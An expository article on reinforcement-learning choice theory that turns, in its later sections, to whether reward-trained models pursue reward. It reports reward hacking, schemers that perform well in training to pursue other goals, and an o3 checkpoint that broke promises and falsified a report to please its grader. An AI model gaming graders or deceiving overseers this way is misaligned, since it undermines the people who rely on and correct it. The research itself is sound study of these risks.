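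If a learner's policy settles, it must settle on a ratifiable policy, provided that the learner's estimates then approach the true action values under that policy and that it eventually almost never picks an action it rates below the best. Suppose the final policy still used an action that was worse than another. The learner would eventually rate that action lower and all but stop choosing it, which contradicts the assumption that the final policy uses it.

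Q-learning meets the condition on estimates if its exploration and step sizes satisfy the requirements of the earlier convergence theorem and small policy changes cause only small changes in the environment. If the agent stops trying some actions, its estimates for them may stay wrong. The proof then shows only that the actions it keeps using are equally good, and an action it has abandoned could be better.

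A policy that meets this looser condition is weakly ratifiable. Always taking one box qualifies, since there is only one action to compare. A learner that settled on one box early and never tried taking both could therefore go on collecting 10 per trial, while continued exploration would halve its reward.

In a problem with one state, where each choice affects only its own reward, an action's value is its reward per choice. A weakly ratifiable policy is then one under which every option the agent chooses has the same reward per choice. This condition is the matching law, although Bell and colleagues don't mention it. Weak ratifiability and matching both arise because the learner ignores how changing its policy would change the rewards. The stronger condition corresponds to the resting points of melioration, since it also rules out staying with one option when the other currently gives more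 reward.

The softmax Q-learner that failed to match in Sakai and Fukai's task had a fixed β, but the softmax learners in this theorem become steadily less noisy, so a smaller and smaller difference between their estimates can sustain an uneven split.

Philosophers disagree about whether a rational agent's policy has to be ratifiable. The theorem concerns only which policies a certain kind of learner can converge to, so it doesn't settle that disagreement.

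### How much a learner can lose

The loss can be far larger than in Newcomb's problem. In another of Bell and colleagues' examples, an agent chooses action 1 with probability p. The average reward is 1 − 100(p − 1/2)² for action 1 and −100(p − 1/2)² for action 2. Action 1's average reward is always exactly 1 higher, but both rewards drop steeply as p moves away from 1/2.

| Probability of action 1 | Reward from action 1 | Reward from action 2 | Average reward |
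|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.505 | 0.9975 | −0.0025 | 0.5025 |
| 0.7 | −3.0 | −4.0 | −3.3 |
| 1 | −24 | −25 if tried | −24 |

The average reward is p − 100(p − 1/2)², which is highest at p = 0.505. This policy is not even weakly ratifiable, because the agent uses both actions and action 1 gives a higher reward. A learner that correctly estimates at every step that action 1 is better, and shifts towards it, will move away from this point until it reaches p = 1, where its average reward is −24.

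A ratifiable policy can also be the best one. In the Death in Damascus problem, an agent chooses whether to stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death goes to one of the cities after predicting the agent's policy. The agent gets a reward of 10 if it avoids Death. In an asymmetric version, it gets 5 if Death finds it in Aleppo and nothing if Death finds it in Damascus. If the agent goes to Aleppo with probability a, its expected reward is 10 − 5a in Aleppo and 10a in Damascus. The two are equal when a = 2/3, which also maximises the average reward. In simulations, softmax learners reliably reached this policy if they reduced their noise slowly enough.

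A problem can also have several ratifiable policies that earn very different rewards. Suppose an agent plays against an opponent with the same policy, and gets 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B and nothing otherwise. Always choosing A earns 2 and always choosing B earns 1, yet both are ratifiable. Choosing A one time in three is also ratifiable, but it earns only 2/3 on average and is an unstable crossing like those in melioration.

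### Learners that never settle

Bell and colleagues proved that every problem of this kind has a ratifiable policy if the environment responds smoothly to the policy, but a learner may never find it. In the symmetric version of Death in Damascus, where an agent that is found earns no reward in either city, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city with equal probability. An ε-greedy agent chooses the action it rates highest except for occasional random exploration, so it can never give both cities equal probability on a given trial, and its policy never converges.

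Its overall record might not show this. Suppose such an agent chooses its favourite city 99% of the time and changes favourites now and then, so that it spends half its days in each city. An observer who counted its choices would see the same even split that the best policy produces. But Death nearly always knows where to go, so the agent earns about 0.2 per day instead of 5.

Softmax agents can also fail to converge. Bell and colleagues constructed a problem with three actions in which the only ratifiable policy is an even mixture, but an agent close to that mixture learns to move away from it. They proved that a softmax agent whose noise falls slowly to zero will almost surely never settle on any policy. They suspect, but haven't proved, that the same is true in a version of rock-paper-scissors where a loss subtracts ten times as much reward as a win adds and the opponent copies the agent's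 policy. In their simulations, ε-greedy agents switched between moves in longer and longer cycles, much like Zschache's players in Shapley's game.

### Scoring whole policies

These learners go wrong because they assign values to actions when the environment responds to policies. An obvious remedy is to assign values to whole policies instead. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Azam and colleagues (2026) built agents that do this. An ordinary Bayesian agent gives each possible world a probability and averages over them. An infra-Bayesian agent can also keep a set of possible worlds without giving them probabilities. It works out how much each policy would earn in the worst of those worlds and chooses the policy that would earn the most.

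The agent was tested on Newcomb's problem with 10 in the closed box and 1 in the open one. The predictor's accuracy α ranged from 0.5, which is guessing, to 1. Raising p, the probability of taking only the closed box, increases the expected payoff from the closed box by 10(2α − 1) per unit of p and reduces the expected payoff from the open box by 1 per unit. Taking one box is therefore better when α is above 0.55, and the agent took one box in those cases. The same approach found the best policies in Death in Damascus and the coordination game.

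This result is weaker than it sounds because the agent already had the full table of payoffs and the predictor's accuracy. It had nothing to learn and faced no real uncertainty, so an agent that calculated the average reward of each policy, without worst-case reasoning, would have done just as well. The experiment shows that scoring policies avoids the problem, but not that the agent could learn the scores.

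In another experiment, on a task with two options, worst-case reasoning reduced losses when the agent's beliefs were badly wrong but increased them when the beliefs were right. In risky worlds, the option that usually gave more reward also carried a small chance of losing 1,000. When 99% of worlds were risky, a Bayesian agent that had put the risk at only 1% lost a median of about 610 compared with the best policy, while the infra-Bayesian agent lost about 10. When 99% of worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent lost about 40, while a Bayesian agent with the right beliefs lost 0.4. So far the agents work only on problems with a single state.

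Bell and colleagues mention a more direct approach, in which an agent learns to predict expected reward from the policy itself. This avoids the problem in principle, but they leave open whether it is practical.

### Reward with a penalty for change

Developers of language models often want an agent that varies its choices. A language model assigns a probability to every possible text, and developers can fine-tune it with reinforcement learning by rewarding the texts they prefer. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that if only reward counted, the best policy would produce the highest-scoring text every time. To prevent this, developers usually subtract from the reward a penalty for moving away from the original model.

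The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. If π(x) is the new probability of text x and π₀(x) the original, or reference, probability, the divergence is

KL(π, π₀) = Σ π(x) log(π(x)/π₀(x)).

It is zero when the two models are the same and positive otherwise. Training then aims to maximise the average reward minus β × KL(π, π₀), where β is the weight of the penalty. (A higher β here means more varied choices, whereas a higher softmax β means less varied ones.) The best policy is

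π\*(x) = π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β)/Z,

where r(x) is the reward and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, we can use an identity given in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026). The objective equals β log Z − β × KL(π, π\*). The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the divergence in the second is never negative, so the objective is highest when π = π\*.

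Suppose the original model gives each of two answers half the time, and their rewards are 1 and 0. With β = 1, the best policy gives the better answer e/(e + 1) of the time, or 73%.

| Better answer / worse answer | Average reward | Penalty | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 73% / 27% | 0.73 | 0.11 | 0.62 |
| 100% / 0% | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.31 |

With β = 0.1, the penalty matters much less, and the best policy gives the better answer 99.995% of the time.

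A model that gives the worse answer 27% of the time is therefore maximising reward minus the penalty. It does not obey the matching law, because the better answer supplies all of the reward but the model chooses it only 73% of the time. Adding 10 to both rewards would leave the split at 73 to 27, because the split depends only on the difference between the rewards, whereas the matching law depends on ratios of reward. As with two ratio schedules, a model that gives both answers some of the time can obey the matching law only if their rewards are equal.

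Even then, a mixture is weak evidence of matching. If two correct answers have the same reward and the original model preferred one of them by 9 to 1, the best policy keeps that ratio whatever β is, but any other ratio would satisfy the matching law equally well. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) use this kind of calculation to explain why trained models often give such similar answers. With a weak penalty or equal rewards, the best policy for the objective often gives a narrow range of answers, so a better optimiser wouldn't restore the variety. To fix this, GX-Chen and colleagues raise the reward for good answers that the original model rarely gave, so that the best policy makes all good answers equally likely.

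### Rewarding randomness itself

Designers of other agents add a bonus for entropy, which measures how evenly a policy spreads its choices. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) shows that the KL penalty is an entropy bonus plus a term that depends on the reference probabilities. If the reference policy gives every action the same probability, that term is constant and both methods have the same optimum, the softmax rule.

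With β at about 2.1, the softmax agent's choices in the guessing game are exactly those that maximise reward plus about 0.47 times entropy. The agent may therefore not be a noisy reward maximiser.

In *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, Eysenbach and Levine (2019) call entropy-regularised learning a form of probability matching and compare it to the behaviour of animals and people. They use the term loosely, because their agent chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward, not to the probability that the action is right.

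They also ask when such randomness would be useful, and one of their answers concerns an agent that doesn't know its goal. Suppose that a cookie is in the left jar with probability 0.9 and in the right jar with probability 0.1. The agent looks in one jar at a time, using the same probabilities on every attempt, until it finds the cookie. If it looks left with probability q, the expected number of attempts is

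0.9/q + 0.1/(1 − q).

Always looking left would never find the cookie if it were on the right. Probability matching takes 2 attempts on average, and so does looking left half the time. The best policy without memory is to look left 75% of the time, with probabilities proportional to the square roots of 0.9 and 0.1, which takes 1.6 attempts on average. An entropy-regularised agent learns this policy if the reward for each jar is half the logarithm of the probability that it holds the cookie. An agent that remembered where it had looked would do better by trying the left jar and then the right, which takes 1.1 attempts on average.

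### Sampling in proportion to reward

Some agents are designed to choose options in proportion to their reward. *Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation* (Bengio, Jain and colleagues, 2021) introduced generative flow networks, or GFlowNets. Its main example is drug design, where an agent builds molecules piece by piece and the reward is a quick estimate of how promising each molecule is. Because the estimate may be wrong, chemists would rather test a varied batch of good candidates than many copies of the one with the highest score. A GFlowNet is therefore trained to produce each molecule with a probability equal to its share of the total reward over all possible molecules.

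One difficulty is that an agent can often build the same molecule in several ways. Suppose one molecule has a reward of 3 and a single building sequence, and another has a reward of 1 and three sequences. A method that treats every sequence as a separate product will give each molecule a total weight of 3, and so produce each half the time.

A GFlowNet treats the building process as a network of pipes. Each finished molecule drains an amount of water equal to its reward, here 3 and 1, so 4 units must enter at the start. At every intermediate stage, the water flowing in must equal the water flowing out. The GFlowNet learns flows that satisfy these conditions, and the agent picks each next step with probability proportional to the flow along it. The agent then produces the first molecule 75% of the time, regardless of how many routes lead to the second.

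Tiapkin, Morozov and colleagues (2023) showed in *Generative Flow Networks as Entropy-Regularized RL* that training a GFlowNet is equivalent to entropy-regularised reinforcement learning, so such an agent maximises a reward plus an entropy term. The reward is the logarithm of the original final reward, with a correction for multiple routes to the same outcome. If each of the two molecules had only one route, the 75–25 split would score 1.39 on this objective, compared with 1.10 for always producing the better molecule.

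The matching law concerns the total reward obtained from each option, which depends on how often the agent chose it, so choosing in proportion to the reward per choice is different from matching. The first molecule has three times the reward and the agent produces it three times as often, so it supplies nine times as much reward in total. It therefore supplies 90% of the reward from 75% of the choices, which is a sensitivity of 0.5 in Baum's equation. A probability matcher in the guessing game has the same sensitivity.

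Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, reach the same proportions by dividing each outcome's reward by the current probability of that outcome. At 75% and 25%, the scaled rewards are equal (3/0.75 = 4 and 1/0.25 = 4), so the agent obeys the matching law for the scaled rewards but not for the original ones. As on an interval schedule, an option yields less scaled reward per choice the more often the agent chooses it.

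The average scaled reward is 3 + 1 = 4 under every policy that uses both outcomes, so the agent can't improve it. The policy changes only because the training rule uses another truncated gradient, which treats the probabilities in the denominator as constants. This update increases the sum of each outcome's reward times the logarithm of its probability, which is highest at the 75–25 split. The reward scaling was designed to produce matching, so the result is not evidence of a natural tendency to match.

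When all outcomes give the same reward, the probabilities in Sinha and colleagues' equation stop changing, because no outcome is better than average. Their claim that ordinary reward maximisation makes a policy collapse to one outcome even in this case is therefore too strong, though random variation in the samples could still push the policy towards one outcome.

An agent that chooses in proportion to reward can end up maximising. Xu and Yun (2019), in *Reinforcement with Fading Memories*, studied an agent that picks options roughly in proportion to the rewards it remembers from each, with a small minimum chance for every option. In an example with four options paying at rates of 8, 6, 4 and 2, an agent that updates its choice much faster than it forgets chooses the best option 81% of the time. With a smaller minimum chance, the figure would be close to 100%. An agent that updates much more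 slowly than it forgets chooses the best option only 37% of the time, because it has forgotten the rewards from every option but the one it chose last.

A better option gives the fast agent more rewards to remember, so the agent chooses it more often and remembers still more rewards from it. Like a meliorator on ratio schedules, the agent eventually concentrates its choices on the best option.

### FlowRL and reward-maximising training

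In *FlowRL*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) applied the GFlowNet idea to language models that solve mathematics and programming problems. They describe their method as matching the distribution of rewards instead of maximising reward, and compare it with two standard methods, PPO and GRPO. GRPO scores several answers to the same question against one another.

| Test | FlowRL | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
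| Six mathematics tests, larger model | 48.4% | 43.3% | 38.3% |
| Six mathematics tests, smaller model | 35.6% | 32.0% | 32.5% |
| AMC 2023 alone, larger model | 73.8% | 76.4% | 76.9% |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 37.4% | 35.1% | 32.8% |

FlowRL did best on average but not on every test. It also scored nearly twice as high as PPO when a language model rated the variety of the solutions.

These results don't show that matching a distribution is better than maximising reward, because FlowRL's target is also the optimum of reward with a KL penalty, apart from adjustments for answer length. The target is the reference probability times exp(βr), so β multiplies the reward instead of dividing it as a KL coefficient would. Zhu and colleagues set β to 15. Even without the length adjustment, if one answer's reward is one standard deviation higher than another's, the target multiplies its odds against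 the other by about 3 million compared with the original model. The target therefore gives almost no probability to wrong answers, and any variety must be among answers with nearly the same reward.

FlowRL's performance also depended heavily on training details. Without a correction for training on answers from a slightly older version of the model, the smaller FlowRL model's average fell from 35.6% to 26.7%, well below both PPO and GRPO.

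A later study makes the cause of FlowRL's advantage even less certain. FlowRL trains an extra network to estimate the constant Z for each question. *GFlowRL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that replacing the network's output with random noise gave an average accuracy of 36.2%, compared with 35.6% for the original. Training may still have pushed the model towards the target distribution, because a number that is the same for every answer to a question has no average effect on the policy update, although a bad estimate makes the update noisier.

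Liu and colleagues instead estimate Z from the answers the model has already produced for the question. Their method stably trained models with up to 235 billion parameters, whereas FlowRL failed to converge on the larger models that use only some of their parameters at a time. Their method again trains towards the policy that maximises KL-penalised reward. "Distribution matching" and "reward maximising" therefore describe two ways of training towards much the same policy, and whether a model trained either way comes to pursue reward is a separate question.

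### Choosing at random in order to learn

An agent that uses Thompson sampling mixes its choices because it is uncertain which option is best. It keeps a probability distribution over the options' average rewards. Before each choice, it draws one value for each option from this distribution and picks the option with the highest value. It therefore chooses each option with the probability that, on present evidence, that option is the best.

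Suppose the agent starts with no idea how often either of two options gives a reward. It tries each once, and only A gives one. The probability that A is better is now 5/6, so the agent chooses A 83% of the time. If A later has 70 rewards from 100 choices and B has 50 from 100, the agent chooses A about 99.8% of the time. If the reward rates stay the same, the agent's choices become less mixed as it learns, and an agent that knew the rates would always choose the better option.

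Designers use this method to earn a high total reward when an agent has to learn the payoffs as it goes. How often the agent chooses each option depends on how uncertain it is, while under the matching law it depends on how much each option has paid. If two options paid 70% and 50% of the time, the agent would split its choices differently after 10 trials than after 100, even with the same shares of the reward. A person watching only the early trials could easily mistake the exploration for matching.

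Eysenbach and Levine note that entropy-regularised learning can also be viewed as Thompson sampling, if we treat the exponential of reward as a belief about which course of action is best. But ordinary Thompson sampling becomes less random as evidence accumulates, while an agent with a fixed entropy bonus stays random.

Thompson sampling also depends on the agent's starting beliefs. In Aryal and colleagues' task with the hidden risk of losing 1,000, a Thompson sampler that wrongly believed most worlds were safe lost a median of about 595 relative to the best policy. This was only slightly less than the 610 lost by a Bayesian agent that always picked the option it thought best. With the right beliefs, the Thompson sampler lost about 29 and the Bayesian agent about 10, because exploring a dangerous option itself led to losses.

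## Whether an agent trained on reward comes to pursue reward

Training on reward makes a language model more likely to produce the kinds of answers that scored well. That doesn't imply that the trained model aims at reward, so that it would behave differently if it learned that its grader, the process that scores its answers, rewarded something else. Seung's rule strengthens whichever choice came before a reward, even in an agent with no idea of what a reward is.

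Suppose developers want a program that works, and the grader runs ten tests on it. A model that aims at working code and a model that aims at passing the tests will behave differently only when the tests could miss a fault, and training may include few such cases.

### The agent that ran past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on a video game called CoinRun, in which the player starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and gets a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right, so getting the coin and going right earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent usually ignored it and carried on to the right-hand end. It still avoided the enemies, so it had kept its skills. The agent had learned to go right instead of to get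 the coin, probably because that was easier.

The agent's score partly hides this, because an agent that ignores the coin will often run into it anyway. In a later study, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59% of levels, while a simple program that moved right and jumped at random got it in 55.5%. When the trained agent missed the coin, it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

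A little variety in the coin's position during training makes an agent much more likely to go after it. Langosco and colleagues found this effect when they placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, trained agents with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level, and those agents learned to find coins anywhere in a level.

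In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, an agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having. When there were instead twice as many keys as chests, the agent tended to collect all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys were useless and collecting them delayed its reward. It had come to pursue keys, which were only a means to reward.

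These agents knew only their games, so they had little opportunity to learn to pursue reward itself. A language model has already read about graders, benchmarks and reinforcement learning before its training on reward begins, so one objective it could learn is "do whatever scores well".

### Turner's argument

Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) is the best-known case against expecting an agent trained on reward to pursue it. Turner argued that such training would probably not produce a reward optimiser, which he defines as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward.

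Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. When the button is pressed, the robot's network is processing the rubbish, the bin and the position of its arm, and the resulting update makes the robot more likely to bin rubbish in similar situations. Later the robot works out that the button causes these updates. In Turner's view, it still has no reason to seize the button, because no decision it made for the sake of the button has ever earned a reward. It even has a reason to leave the button alone, since pressing it would train the robot to press buttons instead of clearing up rubbish. Reward would strengthen the robot's thoughts about reward only if it was already acting on them when the reward came.

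Turner originally wrote that reward reinforces the computations that came before it. He corrected this a few months later because it is not true in general of policy-gradient methods. These methods change the network's parameters in whatever direction makes the rewarded action more likely, which can strengthen computations that had little to do with the original decision. His revised claim is that reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations. This still doesn't make reward the agent's goal, but it gives less assurance about which motives training can strengthen.

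The essay also answers two arguments for the opposite view. One relies on convergence theorems like the one for Q-learning, which requires an agent to try every action in every state infinitely often. Turner points out that a person who learned this way would cross the world to take any sufficiently rewarding drug. A real robot would soon destroy itself if it tried every action, so the theorems don't apply to it.

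The other argument is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. Turner replies that evolution selected for passing on genes, yet people mostly want other things, such as food and friendship. Selecting for reward also selects for anything that always accompanies reward in training, as going right did in CoinRun.

Turner later limited the argument to model-free policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports Gwern's argument that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. An agent that predicts the reward from each possible plan and carries out the one with the highest prediction aims at predicted reward, because its designers built it to choose plans that way.

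Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, raised a more serious objection in the comments on Turner's essay. He argued that a system that understands the world well will tend to earn more reward by choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task, so training should favour the first approach. The objection is strongest where reward and task differ slightly but often. For example, a model trained on people's ratings can almost always score a little higher by working out what the raters will like. Steve Byrnes, another researcher, answered that a small advantage in reward doesn't determine which policy training produces, because other features of training can favour one policy over another. An agent that already has the task as its goal may also avoid exploring actions that would change that goal.

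### What Turner withdrew and what he still predicts

Since 2022, developers have often caught language models "reward hacking", such as by writing code that returns the tests' expected answers without solving the problem. Some people took this as proof that Turner was wrong. He replied that the term covers two behaviours. In specification gaming, a model finds an unintended way to produce output that scores well. In reward optimisation, the model tries to increase the reward signal as an end in itself, for example by overwriting the code that calculates it.

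Turner thinks almost everything observed so far is specification gaming. In one Anthropic experiment designed to lead a model step by step towards rewriting its own reward function, the model rewrote it in far fewer than 1% of about 33,000 trials. When a model writes "to get a higher reward, I should do this", it may only be aiming to do well, or it may be copying how AI systems talk in stories.

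However, Turner has withdrawn one of his arguments and now thinks reward optimisers are more likely than he did in 2022. He had thought that reward-seeking would have to take hold early in training, before a system knew what reward was, just as people come to love their friends before they learn about dopamine. But language models already have the concept when training on reward begins, so thoughts about getting reward can be reinforced from the start. Turner also suspects that models have learned the stereotype of the clever AI that chases reward and may act it out.

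He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not spontaneously produce one. He says he would be proved wrong if someone published a system that chose reward over completing the task more than 70% of the time, across varied tasks, without instructions or demonstrations to that effect. The system would also have to try to influence the reward signal itself, by tampering with it or deceiving whatever assigns it. Disproving a second prediction would also require evidence that the stereotype was not responsible, such as the same result in a model that had never read about AI.

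### Several motives that fit training equally well

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris's behavioural selection model starts from the behaviour that training and developers select, and asks which motives could produce it. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes three families that fit almost equally well:

- Fitness-seekers want reward, or something closely tied to being selected, such as being the model that developers deploy.
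- Schemers want something else in the long run, and perform well in training so that they can pursue it later.
- Kludges are collections of narrower motives and habits that together happen to produce high-scoring behaviour.

Fitness-seekers, schemers and kludges all score about the same, so which one training produces depends on which is easiest for training to find and keep. Redwood Research suggests that fitness-seekers and schemers have an advantage over kludges because a single goal serves them in every task. But a schemer also has to keep checking whether good performance still serves its long-term plan. If that check never changes what the schemer does in training, the check may gradually disappear, leaving a fitness-seeker. Redwood Research presents this as a possibility and considers it far from certain that fitness-seekers will arise.

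A calculation with made-up numbers shows how training on varied tasks could favour a single goal. Suppose a model reasons about its grader in 1% of its attempts, and these attempts earn more reward. On each task, the advantage lasts only until the model has learned good habits for that task. By then, the odds that it reasons about the grader have risen by half. After training on one task, it reasons about the grader in about 1.5% of its attempts.

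Now suppose the model's learned tendency to reason about the grader carries over fully to other tasks, but its habits do not. Each task then multiplies the same odds by 1.5. The model reasons about the grader 37% of the time after 10 tasks and 97% of the time after 20.

The result depends on the assumption that habits don't carry over between tasks. Many useful habits do, such as doing arithmetic carefully or rereading the question, and they involve no thought of a grader. If habits transfer just as well as thinking about the grader, training on 20 tasks teaches them 20 times as fast. The advantage of thinking about the grader then disappears 20 times sooner, and the model again ends up at about 1.5%. Habits may also be easier to acquire, since knowing that a grader wants correct proofs doesn't help much with finding one. Collins's work on people likewise suggests that repetition can build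 habits without any estimate of reward. The argument from variety therefore depends on evidence that reward-seeking transfers better than ordinary skill.

### Teaching two copies opposite beliefs

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research tested directly whether models act on beliefs about their graders. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it has some concept of its grader and adjusts its behaviour to suit what it thinks the grader rewards. The grader may be a scoring program in training, an evaluation or a monitor watching the model at work.

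Reward-seeking in this sense differs from reward hacking. A model that has learned to skip any difficult test without ever thinking about what scores the result is a reward hacker but not a reward-seeker, while a reward-seeker may behave perfectly if its grader is good.

The obvious way to test whether a model pursues reward is to tell it in its instructions what the grader rewards. This sometimes works. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a summary by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), describes a model that answered 4 when a user asked for a random odd number, because a stray note indicated that the grader rewarded even ones. But other models recognised such notes as a test and did what the user asked, in one case because the model expected graders to reward that choice.

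Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what the models believed by training them on invented documents, such as news articles, company memos and style guides. Python programmers can build a list with a one-line expression or a loop. One copy of a model read thousands of documents in which graders reward the one-line style and OpenAI's leadership wants loops. A second copy read documents with the preferences reversed. The documents described what each party wanted but never showed an AI acting on those preferences, so the models had no behaviour to imitate.

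Both copies then did the same programming tasks. If the first uses the one-line style 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A general tendency towards one style would affect both copies and largely cancel out.

The two parties' preferences have to conflict. In early trials with documents about only one party, the models often assumed that everyone else wanted the same thing, so a model that followed the grader's preference might have been trying to please the user.

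### The grader's growing influence on o3

The researchers applied this method to four checkpoints, copies of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 saved at successive stages of a training run. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. They tested three aspects of coding style on 14 sets of tasks and made the grader's preferences conflict with the wishes of users and OpenAI's leadership, and with an invented EU law.

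The average gap in the grader's favour grew from the early to the late checkpoint against all three opponents, and the estimated probability of growth was above 99.9% in each case. The gaps changed comparatively little when the documents set two of the other parties against each other. The grader's advantage clearly grew on short Python problems, but on coding tasks that involved an ethical dilemma, its advantage over users more likely shrank than grew.

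One possible explanation is that the late checkpoint remembered the documents better, as it mentioned them more often in its reasoning. When Højmark and colleagues counted only answers in which the model recalled the preferences correctly, the average gap still grew. This check is limited because very few of the early checkpoint's answers qualified, and on some tasks none did.

In one test of honesty, a model needs a file-editing tool to finish a programming task, but its supervisor will give it the necessary access only if it promises never to use that tool. The table shows how often the model made the promise and broke it.

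| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Swapping the beliefs roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise at the early checkpoint and multiplied them by nearly 70 at the late one. The late checkpoint followed the grader's preference under both sets of beliefs, even when that meant keeping its promise against what it had learned about its developers' wishes. Its 87% rate of broken promises was also close to its rate before it read any documents, so it already behaved much like a model that expects a reward for finishing at any cost.

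In a second test, the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies a regulatory report. The pattern was similar, with a small gap early in training and a large one late.

### Checking the measure on known cases

A method that always pointed to the grader would have produced some of these results, so Højmark and colleagues tested theirs on three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, trained to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. On the other three sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on average. They attribute this to weak training and to the original model's lean towards the grader. That is plausible, but it makes the gap's growth from one checkpoint to the next better evidence than the size of any single gap.

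Another check used two models that Redwood Research had trained on programming tasks, where they learned to hack the reward by altering the tests. After training, the average gap in list-building style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Redwood Research had independently judged that Kimi K2.5 learned less from the training.

This is the best evidence that the method measures something general. A narrow habit of altering tests would not explain why a model builds lists differently when its beliefs about graders change. The documents also never mentioned the tricks the hackers had learned.

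The o3 results come from only one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. Training a model on millions of words of invented documents may change it in ways the researchers didn't intend, and more capable models may detect implanted beliefs. The checkpoints had no safety training, so we can't infer from them how the released version of o3 would behave.

Similar evidence comes from another developer's model. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic found internal signs of reasoning about graders in Claude Fable 5, even when the model wrote nothing about them. These signs grew over training, and when researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward.

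### How far each side's claims survive

Turner is still right that being trained on reward does not logically imply pursuing it. The early o3 checkpoint had also learned from reward, yet its honesty depended much less on what it believed the grader wanted. Anyone who says that a model pursues reward needs evidence about that model beyond the fact that it was trained on reward.

His registered predictions also stand. The late checkpoint broke a promise to finish a task, but it did not tamper with the reward signal, and the researchers had to implant the beliefs that revealed its priorities. The essay's broader expectation, that reward would be at most a secondary motive, looks weaker because beliefs about the grader outweighed both a promise and the developers' stated wishes in the honesty tests.

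Mallen and Shlegeris's claim that reward-seeking is one of the motives training can produce now has good support. The explanation that variety in training tasks leads to reward-seeking remains untested, because nobody trained o3 on fewer kinds of task for comparison. The results also don't show which motive causes the behaviour. A model that values approval for its own sake and a schemer that wants approval only to avoid being retrained could both follow the grader, and Højmark and colleagues deliberately count both as reward-seekers.

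Redwood Research proposes an "honest test" that might distinguish a model that wants reward on the present task from one that wants above all to stay in use. Developers would truthfully offer the model full control of its own training inside a sealed environment. A model that wants reward should set its reward to the maximum, even though the developers will see this and may decide not to deploy the model. A model that wants to stay in use should decline. The test works only if the model believes the offer, and if developers train models not to take it, the models may just learn that such offers are false.

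## What an observer can infer about an agent's objective

If a model follows its grader, its objective may be approval itself, or it may be avoiding retraining, with approval only as a means. The same uncertainty arises with a pigeon choosing between two keys, or with anyone whose aims we have to infer from their choices. Computer scientists call the general problem of finding the reward function behind a policy inverse reinforcement learning. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts with a reward function and looks for a good policy.

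Researchers have used inverse reinforcement learning to study animal behaviour and to teach robots from demonstrations. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that different uses have different requirements. A robot that only has to copy a demonstrator can use the wrong reward function if it leads to the right movements, but an observer who wants to know the demonstrator's objective needs the right one.

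### Three standard behavioural models

To infer an agent's reward function from its choices, an observer needs a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how the reward function produces behaviour. Most algorithms use one of three models. The simplest assumes that the agent is optimal, meaning that in every state it takes an action with the highest value Q\*(s, a), the return it would get if it acted as well as possible afterwards.

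A Boltzmann-rational agent makes mistakes, but it makes those that lose a lot of reward less often than those that lose little. It applies the softmax rule to the same values, and a higher β means fewer mistakes.

A maximum causal entropy agent wants reward and randomness together. It maximises the expected value of

Σ γᵗ[R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) + αH(π(sₜ))],

where H is the entropy of its choice in each state and α is the weight it gives to entropy. Its best policy is also a softmax, but of values that include the entropy still to come.

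The last two models can predict different behaviour. Suppose one door leads to a room with a single prize worth 1, and another leads to a room with two such prizes, of which the agent may take only one. The agent can get the same reward through either door, so a Boltzmann-rational agent picks each door half the time. A maximum causal entropy agent prefers the second door because it can then randomise between the two prizes. If it hardly discounts the future, it picks that door about two-thirds of the time. An observer who mistook this agent for a Boltzmann-rational one would wrongly conclude that the second room held better prizes.

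All three models assume that the agent is maximising something, more or less successfully. An agent that matches may not be.

### Three observers of the same choices

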